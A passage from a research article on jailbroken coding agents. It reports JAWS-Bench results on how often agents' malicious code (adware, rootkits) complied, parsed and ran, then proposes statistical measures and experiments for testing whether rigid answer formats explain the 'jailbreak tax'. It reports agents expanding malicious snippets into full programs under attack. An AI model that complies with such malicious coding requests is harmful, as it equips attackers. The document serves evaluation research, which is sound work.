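2. The harm judge, also a language model, decides whether the result could cause harm.
3. The syntax judge checks that all the files parse.
4. The run-time judge, an agent that can't edit the files, runs the program in an isolated environment. The program passes if it finishes without an error.

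A result that fails one judge goes no further. All the percentages below are shares of the original requests, except in the last column.

| Setting | Complied | Judged harmful | Parsed | Ran | Compliant answers that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% | 45% |
| Single file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% | 6% |
| Multi-file | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% | 37% |

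In every setting, fewer than half of the compliant answers led to code that ran. Small differences between the settings mean little, because the averages for the empty setting appear to include one more model than those for the other settings.

Compliance was also a poor guide to which model produced the most running code. Judged by compliance alone, Llama 3.1 70B would have looked more dangerous than Qwen3-235B, because in the empty setting it complied with 74.4% of the requests and Qwen3-235B with 50.7%. But Qwen3-235B produced running code for 33.7% of the requests, compared with 22.7% for Llama.

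Saha and colleagues distinguish harm from compliance because a compliant agent may produce only "educational templates". They think this happened more often with the Llama models, which gave some answers that were instructional, incomplete or about preventing the attack. On average, though, the rates of compliance and harm differ by only about three percentage points in the empty setting.

That small gap doesn't prove that nearly all the compliant answers contained programs, because in the empty setting the harm judge's instructions also count a written guide to coding the malicious function as harmful. The syntax results are better evidence, since about 91% of the harmful answers in that setting parsed. If the syntax judge rejected answers without code, fewer than one in ten were guides alone. An agent that gave its five steps of advice in the chat and saved no file would not appear in these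 figures, because the refusal judge counts an empty workspace as a refusal.

Agents may also be less likely than chatbots to stop at a description, because their job is to create files. In the agents' logs, Saha and colleagues saw them expand partial snippets into full programs over several turns. A chatbot that gives only one answer can't do this. JAWS-Bench reports no syntax or run-time results for models answering without an agent.

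### Why so little of the code ran

The losses came at different points in the two settings. In the empty setting, most of the harmful code parsed, but only about half of what parsed also ran. In the single-file setting, nearly two thirds of the harmful answers failed to parse, and five sixths of those that parsed failed to run.

Saha and colleagues traced part of the single-file collapse to editing. The agents had to replace a marker with the missing code, and in roughly half of the runs at least one replacement failed. Most agents recovered, and the problem lasted to the end in about 11% of runs, too few to explain the fall from 71.2% to 4.3%. Other common causes were references to missing libraries, programs with no starting point, and partial edits that left the files inconsistent. None of these involves headers or numbered steps, though a partial edit could have many causes.

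The larger projects gave better results even though they looked harder. Saha and colleagues suggest that the surrounding files helped by showing the agent which libraries to use, where the program starts and what the missing function has to connect to.

The share of programs that ran also varied by type. About 91% of the adware that the judge considered harmful ran, compared with 41% of the rootkits, which hide inside an operating system and often need special privileges. The run-time judge also requires a program to finish, so a strict reading of that rule would fail a harmless, working web server, which is supposed to run until someone stops it. Some of the programs that failed may therefore have been usable outside the test.

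The judges seem fairly reliable. Human readers disagreed with the language-model judges on three of 100 sampled results, all in the empty setting, and found no mistakes in 50 run-time verdicts. But the harm judge decided whether code followed the request by reading it, and no judge ran the programs against known correct results, so this check is weaker than unit tests.

JAWS-Bench also has no matched baseline. The same agents might have failed to produce running code for many harmless requests of similar difficulty, so the drop from 60.5% to 27.2% does not measure a jailbreak tax. It does not measure the effect of optimised attacks either, because the requests in the empty setting came from an existing collection and no automated search adjusted them to each model. All the models in the main results are now old, and newer ones are much better at programming.

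Code from jailbroken models can also be far more reliable than these figures suggest. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) found in *CodeMimicry* that 97.1% of the code from successful attacks on eight models parsed and ran, though they did not test whether it performed the requested task.

### What most tests leave out

Most tests of malicious coding requests don't provide the data for a table like the one for JAWS-Bench. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of such requests from 2023 to 2025. Most measure only whether the model refuses, and JAWS-Bench is the only one with separate judgments of compliance, harm, syntax and whether the code runs.

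A few others measure more than refusal. RedCode and CIRCLE score what happens when the code runs, and some of RedCode's tests check whether a particular operation took place, which comes closer to testing the task itself. MalwareBench grades answers on four levels, from irrelevant to fully realised malicious code. It also compared automatic grades with those of human experts on 300 answers, and the best automatic judge matched the experts on about 80% of them. None of the thirteen sets reports how well independent human raters agreed on its refusal labels.

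The gap exists partly because Young and Moody reviewed only sets that test refusal and left out those that test whether ordinary code is correct or secure. Even so, the sets designed to elicit code from jailbroken models contain little information about how useful that code is.

Young and Moody also separate requests for knowledge, such as how a type of malicious program works, from requests to write one. In their unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, every model refused the requests for knowledge more often than the matching requests for code, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. A single refusal rate for both kinds of request hides this difference. A fixed list of steps blurs the same distinction, because it gives an explanation to a user who asked for a program. A test that records only refusals still counts that answer as a success.

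Judges that look for harmful code can make the same mistake. In *RedCodeAgent* (2025), people checked answers that a language-model judge had passed as successful malicious code, and agreed with the judge 90.5% of the time. When the judge was wrong, it had typically passed incomplete code or an abstract description with no implementation. The check doesn't show how many descriptions passed as code, or whether they shared a layout.

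### Is a fixed format to blame?

No study has linked the loss on jailbroken code to a fixed format. The main studies of the jailbreak tax didn't test code, although Nikolić and colleagues suggest cybersecurity as a field where researchers might reliably grade genuinely harmful tasks. Kabir and Tiganj included a programming test, but the retrained model that scored zero on it did almost as badly on school mathematics, so the damage wasn't specific to code.

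Experiments on harmless tasks show that a badly chosen form can ruin an otherwise good answer. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studied constrained decoding, in which a program stops the model from writing anything that would break a set of grammar rules. This improved results, especially for small models, when the rules covered the whole programming language, but rules that excluded some valid programs reduced functional correctness by up to 97%.

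The size of a restriction was a poor guide to the damage it did. In one experiment, forbidding an optional space before the equals sign lowered scores the most, while forbidding comments did not lower them compared with the full rules. A model that normally writes the space has to change its output every time the rules block it. The researchers compared each output with a reference solution rather than running it, so the scores partly reflect how closely the text matched.

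A forced form can also make a model describe the work instead of doing it. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on problems while a grammar forced its answers into particular formats. In XML, which labels each part of a text, accuracy fell by 59 percentage points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. Its answers also shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. When the model used the same format without the grammar, accuracy stayed close to normal, so the enforcement caused the loss.

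That placeholder is much like "convert each date with a suitable library", but the problems were not coding tasks and the model was not under attack. The same model did well when the grammar enforced JSON, a result that *The Format Tax* attributes to the model's training on that format. Letting models reason before answering removed nearly all of the loss.

In both experiments, software enforced the format, so the model could not deviate from it. A jailbroken model that only tends to write numbered steps is less constrained, because it can still put a complete program inside one of them.

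## How can the rigidity of answers be measured?

To measure rigidity, researchers can collect answers to several kinds of request, reduce each answer to its layout, calculate how much the layouts vary and how much they depend on the request, and compare the results with a matched baseline. Most of these techniques already exist for other purposes, but many common measures of variety compare wording or meaning instead of layout.

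### Collecting the answers

The requests should be harmless proxy tasks that call for different layouts, such as instructions, letters, explanations and programs, in roughly equal numbers. The 910 questions in *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, could serve as a starting point. They cover seven types of task, including creative writing, code generation, decision analysis and explaining concepts. A language model removed any explicit formatting requirements from the questions taken from public collections, so that the tested model, rather than the question, would determine the layout of the answer.

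Each request needs several answers, because one answer can't show whether the model would choose the same layout again. Gao and colleagues collected only one unrestricted answer per question from each model, which they list as a limitation. The attacked model and the baseline should also have the same sampling settings and length limit.

### Reducing an answer to a skeleton

Most assistants format their answers in Markdown, so a program can extract much of an answer's structure. In *MDEval*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) converted each answer to HTML, the code behind web pages, and kept only the tags that mark headers, lists and other elements. They warn against searching for the Markdown symbols directly, because Markdown has several dialects and different symbols can mean the same thing. For example, a hyphen and an asterisk can both begin a list item, and conversion gives both the same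 tag. Mathematical formulas don't convert properly, so Chen and colleagues added their own tag for formulas.

*LatentMD* cites bug reports from three products in which a code block inside another block displayed wrongly. If the converter ends a block too early, it treats the rest of the program as ordinary text. A Python comment begins with the same symbol as a Markdown header, so any comment in that text can appear in the skeleton as a header. Researchers should compare a sample of the skeletons with the original answers, especially those that contain code.

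Researchers who reduce answers to formatting skeletons also have to decide how much detail to keep. Suppose two answers both have a header, a bulleted list of three materials and a numbered list, but one has five steps and the other seven. Their skeletons differ if every list item counts, but are identical if each list counts as one element. Too much detail can make every skeleton unique and hide a collapse, while too little can make every answer look the same. It is safest to choose the rule before looking at the results and to report them at two levels of detail.

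### Counting the skeletons

The simplest measure is the share of answers that have the most common skeleton. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining answers vary. If 40% of answers have the most common skeleton, the other 60% could be spread across three skeletons or sixty.

Entropy takes all the shares into account. If p is the share of answers with a given skeleton, then

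H(S) = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where the sum runs over all the skeletons. The result is in bits. Raising 2 to the power of H(S) gives the effective number of formats, which is the number of equally common skeletons that would have the same entropy.

For shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.85 bits. The table compares this with a set in which one skeleton dominates.

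| Shares of the four skeletons | Entropy | Effective formats | Chance that two random answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.85 bits | 3.6 | 70% |
| 91%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 0.58 bits | 1.5 | 17% |

Both sets contain four skeletons, so a simple count would not distinguish them.

The last column is 1 − Σp², the chance that two answers have different skeletons. D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* for problems with several correct solutions. They calculated it only from correct answers, because the number of different solutions in a sample also depends on how often the model is right. Similarly, the number of different skeletons depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose two models share the 40/30/20/10 mix whenever they answer, but one always answers and the other refuses 80% of the time.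 Ten attempts will yield about 3.5 different skeletons from the first and 1.5 from the second. The chance that two answers differ is 70% for both, so using this measure avoids mistaking a weak attack for a rigid layout.

D'Aliberti and colleagues found that accurate models can give less varied answers than inaccurate ones. Seven frontier models got 99.1% of the answers right, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23.2% of the time on average. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 57.0% on the same measure, though it solved only 27.3% of its problems. The researchers removed differences in presentation from the frontier models' answers before comparing them, so layout didn't affect those models' scores.

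A few answers per request may be enough for this measure. When d'Aliberti and colleagues took 32 answers instead of 8 per problem from their smaller models, the result changed by at most one percentage point. Finding rare alternatives takes far more answers. On programming problems with several hundred known solutions, 512 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol produced between one and four different solutions.

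### Why entropy is not enough

A model can use many skeletons and still ignore the request. Suppose a test has four equally common tasks and a model uses four skeletons equally often. The entropy is 2 bits whether the model gives each task its own skeleton or chooses one at random every time. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. Its formula is a rearrangement of the identity that Wang and colleagues used for reasoning text:

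I(T;S) = H(S) − H(S|T)

Here T is the type of task and H(S|T) is the average entropy of the skeletons within one type.

| How the model chooses its layout | H(S) | H(S\|T) | I(T;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own skeleton | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Every task gets the same even mix of four | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Every answer has the same skeleton | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
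| Each task has two skeletons of its own, used equally | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The second and third models have both stopped adapting their layout to the task, but entropy would detect only the third. Mutual information alone isn't enough either, because a model that places headers and lists at random would also score zero, even though it might produce hundreds of layouts. Format collapse requires both low mutual information and a small effective number of formats.

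Using mutual information to measure the layout of answers is a proposal, since nobody appears to have done it. The closest precedent is from Wang and colleagues, who found that entropy could be a misleading measure of reasoning text. Across their training runs, one estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy.

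They also devised a version that is easier to interpret. For each reasoning text, they calculated how likely the model was to write it in response to each input in a batch, then counted how often the true input made the text most likely. With 64 inputs, complete template collapse would give a success rate of about 1.6%, the same as chance. The equivalent test for layout would be to guess the type of task from the skeleton. With four equally common types, the guess would be right 25% of the time if the layout revealed nothing and 100% of the time if each type had its own skeleton.

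Small samples inflate mutual information. If 40 answers cover four tasks and four skeletons that are unrelated, a standard approximation predicts a score of about 0.16 bits by chance, compared with about 0.016 bits for 400 answers. Overly detailed skeletons make the error much worse. If each of the 40 answers has a unique skeleton, the measured score is the full 2 bits, even if the model chose every layout at random.

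Shuffling the task labels among the answers many times and recalculating the score each time shows how high a score chance alone would produce. For the guessing test, researchers should use half of the requests to learn which skeleton goes with which task, and test the guesses on the other half.

### Measuring partial similarity

Entropy treats two skeletons as different even if they differ by a single paragraph. Edit distance is more forgiving. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. Chen and colleagues divide this by the length of the longer sequence:

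similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer skeleton

Suppose one answer has a header, a bulleted list and a numbered list, and another has a header, a paragraph and a numbered list. Replacing one of the three elements makes them identical, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. An answer with only a paragraph and a code block shares no elements with the first, so their similarity is zero. Each layout element should count as one symbol, since otherwise the result depends on how many letters the HTML tags contain.

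Averaging the similarity over all pairs of answers gives a score for the whole set. It is more informative to calculate separate averages for pairs from the same type of task and pairs from different types. If a model adapts its layout to the task, the first average should be higher. If its format has collapsed, the two averages should be about equal and both high. If it arranges its answers at random, they should be about equal and low.

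In *MDEval*, Chen and colleagues use the formula for a different purpose, comparing each answer with a version that GPT-4o has reformatted. A high score means that the original was already well formatted, so a model that put every answer into the same tidy template could do well.

Mistakes in labelling the elements lower the similarity, so even identical layouts could look different. *STRONG* (2023) applies the same formula to summaries of legal opinions, using a program to label the role of each sentence. When the program labelled summaries written by people, the similarity to the correct structure was only 0.781, while a perfect program would have scored 1.

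### Comparing wording

Several popular measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives a formula for repetition within one text:

repetition = 1 − different n-grams / all n-grams

The sentence "check the seal then check the seal again" contains six three-word sequences, five of them distinct, so its repetition is 1 − 5/6, or about 17%. This measure detects loops within an answer but not format collapse.

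*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) measures repetition across a set of texts. For each four-word sequence in a text, it counts how many other texts contain that sequence, then adds up the counts. The text's score is log(total + 1), and the set's score is the average across its texts. Stock phrases such as "here is a step-by-step guide" raise this score however the answers are laid out.

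Self-BLEU also compares texts with one another. BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the set as the references:

Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(one text, all the others)

A high value means that the texts share a lot of wording, whatever their layout.

Self-BLEU becomes slow for large collections because it compares every text with every other. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

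Compression is much faster. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. The measure is

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

The compression ratio of a set of answers is its original size divided by its compressed size, so 100 kilobytes of answers that compress to 40 have a ratio of 2.5. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* finds that this ratio correlates strongly with most other measures based on word sequences. The paper recommends reporting it with Self-BLEU, repetition across texts and a compression ratio for grammar.

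With the formula above, a higher compression ratio means more repetition, but *SPA* (2026), which uses the ratio to compare rewritten articles, describes lower values as more repetitive. Gzip also looks back only 32 kilobytes, so with long answers it can miss a repeat of a passage that last appeared a dozen answers earlier. Compressing the skeletons instead of the full text would reduce this problem and make the score reflect layout.

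### Comparing grammar and meaning

Two sentences can have the same grammatical pattern with almost no words in common. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

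To find such patterns, Shaib and colleagues label the part of speech of every word and look for sequences of four to eight labels that recur across a collection. They usually keep the 100 most common sequences, which they call templates, and calculate

template rate = texts with at least one template / all texts

templates per word = average templates per text / average words per text

Researchers also calculate the compression ratio of the part-of-speech labels. In the news summaries that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested, this ratio distinguished model-written text from human text more often than any other measure.

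Part-of-speech templates describe sentences, so they can mislead about layout. "Rinse the brush" and "tighten the valve" have the same pattern whether they appear in a numbered list or in running prose, and an explanation and a letter can have the same layout but few sentence patterns in common. However, Shaib and colleagues' definition of a template works for any way of labelling a text, so layout elements could replace parts of speech. The method would then find partly fixed layouts, such as answers that begin differently but all end with a warning, a bulleted list and a summary.

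Measures of meaning use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, turn any measure of similarity into a measure of variety by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1:

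variety of meaning = average of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2 over all pairs

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. According to the paper, noisy or irrelevant text can raise the diversity score, so garbled answers might appear varied.

Embeddings are poorly suited to detecting a fixed layout, because answers about different subjects differ in meaning even if they all have the same five steps. *QUDsim* (2025) found that embedding measures failed to detect the similarity between stories with different events but a similar order of ideas. *QUDsim* instead works out which implicit questions each passage answers and checks whether two texts answer the same ones. This method could reveal a fixed outline written in plain paragraphs, which comparing Markdown skeletons would miss.

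Tevet and Berant tested how well diversity measures detect differences in meaning. They asked people to write sets of replies that all used different words, but only some of the sets varied in meaning. Measures based on word sequences could hardly tell the two kinds of set apart, embedding measures did somewhat better, and human readers did much better than either.

Comparing programs requires a similarity measure suited to code. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that BLEU and a common embedding measure gave poor results on code. It instead compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together, by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Two programs with very different trees may still do the same job, so the edit count doesn't measure correctness. It also doesn't measure the layout of the answer around the code.

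### Labelling format features with a judge

Automatic extraction misses structure that has no markup. An answer can consist entirely of steps introduced by "first", "next" and "finally", yet its extracted skeleton would be a row of paragraphs. A language-model judge can label such features if it has clear definitions. *ReFormBench* contains the most detailed catalogue of definitions for this purpose, with 66 features in eight categories:

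| Category | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs and layout | Single block of text, line breaks, dialogue turns |
| Titles and sections | Document title, section headings, repeated section pattern |
| Lists | Bulleted list, numbered list, nested list |
| Tables and fields | Table, form, glossary entries |
| Openings and closings | Answer first, summary at the end, letter format |
| Reasoning and organisation | Steps, comparison, cause and effect |
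| Emphasis and markers | Bold text, labels, emoji |
| Technical blocks | Code block, formulas, citations |

Gao and colleagues built the catalogue from the unrestricted answers of ten models. A language model checked each answer for a set of known features and listed any others it found, and the researchers then merged equivalent descriptions. They instructed the labelling model to ignore whether the content was correct and to quote evidence from the answer for every feature.

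They also settle common borderline cases. A header that begins with a number counts as a header, not a numbered list. A list of reasons doesn't count as steps unless the order matters, and symbols inside a code block don't count as headers or lists.

The catalogue also covered 95.75% of the format features that a language model identified in answers from four models that weren't used to build it. The most notable gap was code within a sentence, which appeared in the answers of all four.

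In the benchmark, each feature becomes a requirement or a prohibition, and every instruction combines three. For example, an instruction may require section headings and a numbered list but forbid a closing summary. Two language models independently mark each requirement as passed or failed, without knowing which model wrote the answer. They agreed on 87.67% of 150,000 judgments. The researchers reviewed 6,654 of the disagreements and sided with one judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, in 93.9% of them. They didn't check the judgments on which both models agreed.

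Judges can make mistakes even on simple counts. One instruction called for exactly one note in parentheses, and the answer contained two. GPT-5.4 Mini counted both and failed the answer, while the other judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missed one and passed it. A program should therefore count anything marked by unambiguous symbols, and the judge should assess features such as steps and comparisons.

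*ReFormBench* also measures how reliably models that are not under attack depart from their usual format when told to. When told to change a single feature, the best model, Kimi K3, did so everywhere the instructions asked for it in 80.2% of cases. For sets of three features, the rate fell to 50.0%. The researchers had discarded the easiest instructions, so these rates would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

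To measure rigidity with the catalogue, researchers would apply the general definitions to unrestricted answers and record which features each answer has. They could then divide the number of features that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If one answer has a title, a bulleted list, a numbered list and steps, and another has a title, a numbered list, steps and a code block, they share three features out of five, or 60%. Unlike a skeleton, this measure ignores the order of the features. Some of the 66 features, such as cause and effect, concern the content more than the layout, so researchers should leave them out or analyse them separately.

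### Comparing the results with a baseline

Suppose an attacked model and a matched baseline each give 100 answers, 25 for each of four types of task. The baseline writes all its instructions as a header and a numbered list, its letters and explanations as paragraphs, and its programs as a code block followed by a paragraph. For each type of task, the attacked model uses one skeleton for 22 of the 25 answers and three other skeletons once each.

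| Measure | Baseline | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest skeleton | 50% | 88% |
| Entropy | 1.5 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Effective formats | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Mutual information between task and skeleton | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Best possible rate of guessing the task | 75% | 25% |

Even the baseline reaches only 1.5 of the possible 2 bits of mutual information, because letters and explanations both suit plain paragraphs. The attacked model should therefore be compared with the baseline's 1.5 bits. Rigidity can be expressed as the share of the baseline's mutual information that the attacked model has lost, which is 100% here. If the attacked model had scored 0.6 bits, it would have lost 60%. This calculation becomes meaningless when the baseline's score is close to zero.

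The baseline should come from a closely related model, since assistants write differently. Gao and colleagues found an average of 8.1 catalogue features per answer from Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.8 from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 910 questions.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise which of five assistants had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. It was also right 96.8% of the time when telling a Qwen assistant from the same model before assistant training. That earlier version would therefore be a poor baseline, even though it might refuse less. The program relied mostly on wording, but Markdown formatting also helped to distinguish the models.

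Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the requests, keeping all the answers to each request together, and recalculating the difference from the baseline. Sampling individual answers would understate the uncertainty, because answers to the same request are likely to resemble one another. Researchers should also analyze each model separately. In the experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues, different models settled on different solutions, so their combined answers looked more varied than either model's own.

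### Confounds

Refusals left in the sample can make layouts look either more rigid or more adaptable than they are. Refusals are often a single paragraph, so a large number of them can create a dominant skeleton that doesn't reflect the layout of the answers. They can also make layouts look adapted to the task. If a model refuses every request for a letter and gives the same five steps for the other three types of task, the refusals create 0.81 bits of mutual information between task type and layout, even though the model never adapts the layout of an actual answer.

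Researchers should remove the refusals and compare the two models only on requests that both answered. They should keep the useless answers and measure usefulness separately. If they kept only the answers that a judge counted as successes, a judge that gives numbered steps higher scores could by itself make the remaining answers look alike.

Length affects almost every measure. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for full news articles and 2.37 for their first three sentences, though the same journalists wrote both. Controlling for length can change which model looks most repetitive. Among six models that summarised the news, StableLM had the highest compression ratio at first. After the researchers cut all the summaries of each article to the length of the shortest, Llama-2 had the highest.

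Cutting texts to the same length works better for comparing wording than for comparing layout. *SPA* uses the first 100 words of each text, which in many assistants' answers would cover little more than the title and introduction. For skeletons, it is better to compare answers of similar length and report the average number of layout elements. A limit on length can also remove the end of an answer. The small-model study stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so a skeleton would not include any closing sections beyond that point.

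Rigidity cannot be measured with a request set that contains only how-to questions, because calculating mutual information requires more than one type of task. Labelling requests by subject can hide this problem, since a set divided into chemistry, cooking and car repair may still contain only how-to questions. The labels should instead reflect what the user needs to receive, such as a letter or a program.

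Sampling temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer to a request every time, whether or not an attack has caused a collapse. Shaib and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave a model no request and always took the most likely next word. The compression ratio of the parts of speech was 702.8, compared with 5.81 under default sampling. The same change made little difference when the model summarised different sets of film reviews, and about 97% of the summaries contained a template either way.

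Temperature may have only a modest effect on a model's general style. Sun and colleagues trained a program to identify which of five temperatures had produced an answer, and it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A comparison of the attacked model with the baseline should still use the same temperature for both, and repeating it at a second temperature would show whether the difference persists.

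If an attack's wording includes a request for numbered steps, a model that always answers in steps may be following instructions. Researchers should search the full prompt, including any system prompt, for such requests. If they find one, they can add it to the baseline's prompts. If the baseline then also gives numbered steps when asked for letters and programs, the uniform format isn't evidence that the attack made the model more rigid.

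## How can one test whether the format causes the loss?

Researchers can impose a fixed format on a willing model that is not under attack and see whether its accuracy falls. Repeating the test under an attack gives four combinations to compare: with and without the format, each with and without the attack. No published study appears to have run this test on jailbroken answers, but experiments on harmless tasks have covered parts of it. In two of them, models lost much of their score by breaking a required format, though in one of the two, most of the answers that broke the format still contained the right content.

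### Rigid and wrong for the same reason

An attack can make answers both rigid and wrong without the rigidity causing the errors. Suppose an attack scrambles half of 100 harmless questions so badly that the model has difficulty parsing them. It usually answers those questions with a stock template, and it usually gets them wrong.

| Questions | Right answers in the template | Right answers in other layouts |
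|---|---|---|
| Readable | 8 of 10 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Scrambled | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All | 16 of 50 (32%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Overall, answers in the template are right less than half as often as the others. But within the readable questions, and within the scrambled ones, answers in the template are right as often as the others, because the scrambling caused both the template and the errors.

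Causation could also run the other way, if a model that lacks the knowledge to answer fills in a template because it has nothing specific to write. Even if the format and the wrong answers don't cause each other, a judge that passes tidy wrong answers and rejects untidy ones can create an association between them, because the wrong answers it passes will be tidy.

Comparing existing answers can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to change the format and keep everything else the same. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) did this with worked solutions that a model reads before answering. The model had seemed sensitive to errors in the reasoning, but most of that sensitivity disappeared when the researchers removed the closing line that stated the answer. When they added a line with the correct answer to 60 solutions that lacked one, leaving the steps unchanged, accuracy rose from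 16.7% to 56.7%. The added line gave away the answer, so it changed the content as well as the form. A test of headers and numbered steps must use a template that contains no information about the answer.

### The four combinations

The requests should be proxy tasks, and the unattacked replies should come from a matched baseline. For the fixed format, the researchers add an instruction to use one template, such as a title, a list of materials and five numbered steps. For the free format, they give no instruction about layout. They run every request with and without the attack in each format, which gives four combinations.

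Answers may share a layout even when the model is free to choose its format. If an attack has collapsed the model's format, the model will use the template without being told to, so instructing it to do so should change very little. The table gives invented accuracies for four possible results.

| Result | No attack, free | No attack, fixed | Attack, free | Attack, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template can account for the loss | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
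| The template does no harm without an attack | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| The attack and the template do separate damage | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Only the combination does damage | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

In the top row, the template causes as large a loss in an unattacked model as the attack does, and adding the template to the attack causes no further loss. This supports format as the cause only if the attacked model was already using that template, which one can check with the rigidity measures. If its layouts varied, the equal losses are a coincidence.

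The next row suggests that the attack did its damage by some means other than the template, for example by making the question harder to understand. It doesn't quite rule out the template, because a model might handle a template easily in normal conditions and badly under attack. If the attacked model was already using the template in its free answers, this harm would produce the same numbers. Scoring the content separately can help here.

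Separate damage means that the template lowers accuracy but doesn't explain the attack's effect, since the attack lowers accuracy by 30 points in either format. In the bottom row, the attack doesn't lower accuracy when the model answers freely, only when the researchers also impose the template.

The results can be summarised in two numbers for each cause:

average effect of the attack = (effect in free format + effect in fixed format) / 2

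interaction = (effect in fixed format − effect in free format) / 2

In the top row, the attack changes accuracy by −30 points in free format and by 0 in fixed format, so its average effect is −15 and the interaction is +15. In the bottom row, the changes are 0 and −30, so the average effect is again −15 but the interaction is −15. The template's average effect is also −15 in both rows, so reporting only the averages would hide the difference between them.

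*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces these definitions to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. *SameFact* (2026), which crossed two features of a prompt on the same 300 pairs of cases, does not halve the interaction, so it would report 30 points where Yates would report 15. It also notes that one of its two features combined several cues. An attack usually has several parts too, and the experiment can't show which of them caused the loss.

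Researchers who run medical trials often assume that the treatments don't interact. In one trial that Walwyn and colleagues describe, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received aspirin alone, a clot-dissolving drug alone, both or neither. If the drugs don't interact, every patient's result helps to measure the effect of each drug, so researchers can test both drugs with about as many patients as they would need to test one. A test of format collapse can't rely on this assumption, because the format explanation predicts an interaction.

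A result like the top row would be stronger evidence that the template is responsible if the loss were large for letters and programs and small for how-to requests. It would also be stronger if the template and the attack spoiled answers to many of the same requests.

### What the unattacked half has shown

*The Format Tax* comes closest to running the half of the experiment that has no attack. It compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic problems. All six models with downloadable weights lost accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Of the four commercial models, only the oldest lost accuracy on average.

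The Markdown template had one header for reasoning and another for the answer, so it was the closest to the fixed layouts discussed here. It lowered Qwen3-32B's scores by 3.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the test. Another model of the same size, OLMo 3.1 32B, lost 4.3 points on mathematics and almost nothing on the other two tests.

Much of the accuracy loss seems to come from requesting a format rather than from the format itself. Only 55.7% of the downloadable models' answers followed the requested format. When software forced the models to comply, the share rose to 92.2%, but average accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free answers. This is a problem for the four-way test because an attacked model that starts using a template on its own was not asked to use one. The unattacked, fixed-format answers could therefore overstate the loss caused by the template.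 Researchers could estimate the difference by collecting another group of answers to prompts with an equally long instruction about something other than layout.

A fixed format can also raise accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano gained between 7 and 14 points on logic puzzles when asked for a format, and *The Format Tax* suggests that the structure helped it work through the constraints. OLMo's gains on the same puzzles were less convincing, because 16% of its free-format answers were guesses with no reasoning, and excluding them removed three of the four gains. A weak free-format baseline can therefore make a template appear to raise accuracy.

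Of the questions that the downloadable models answered correctly in free format, they got about a quarter wrong in a structured format. The researchers used random sampling and collected only one answer per question in each condition, so some of those answers would have changed even if the format had stayed the same. To check whether the template and the attack spoil the same answers, researchers would also need to know how many answers change between two identical free-format runs.

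### How many requests and repeats

The number of requests depends mainly on the smallest loss that the researchers want to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two conditions on the same questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

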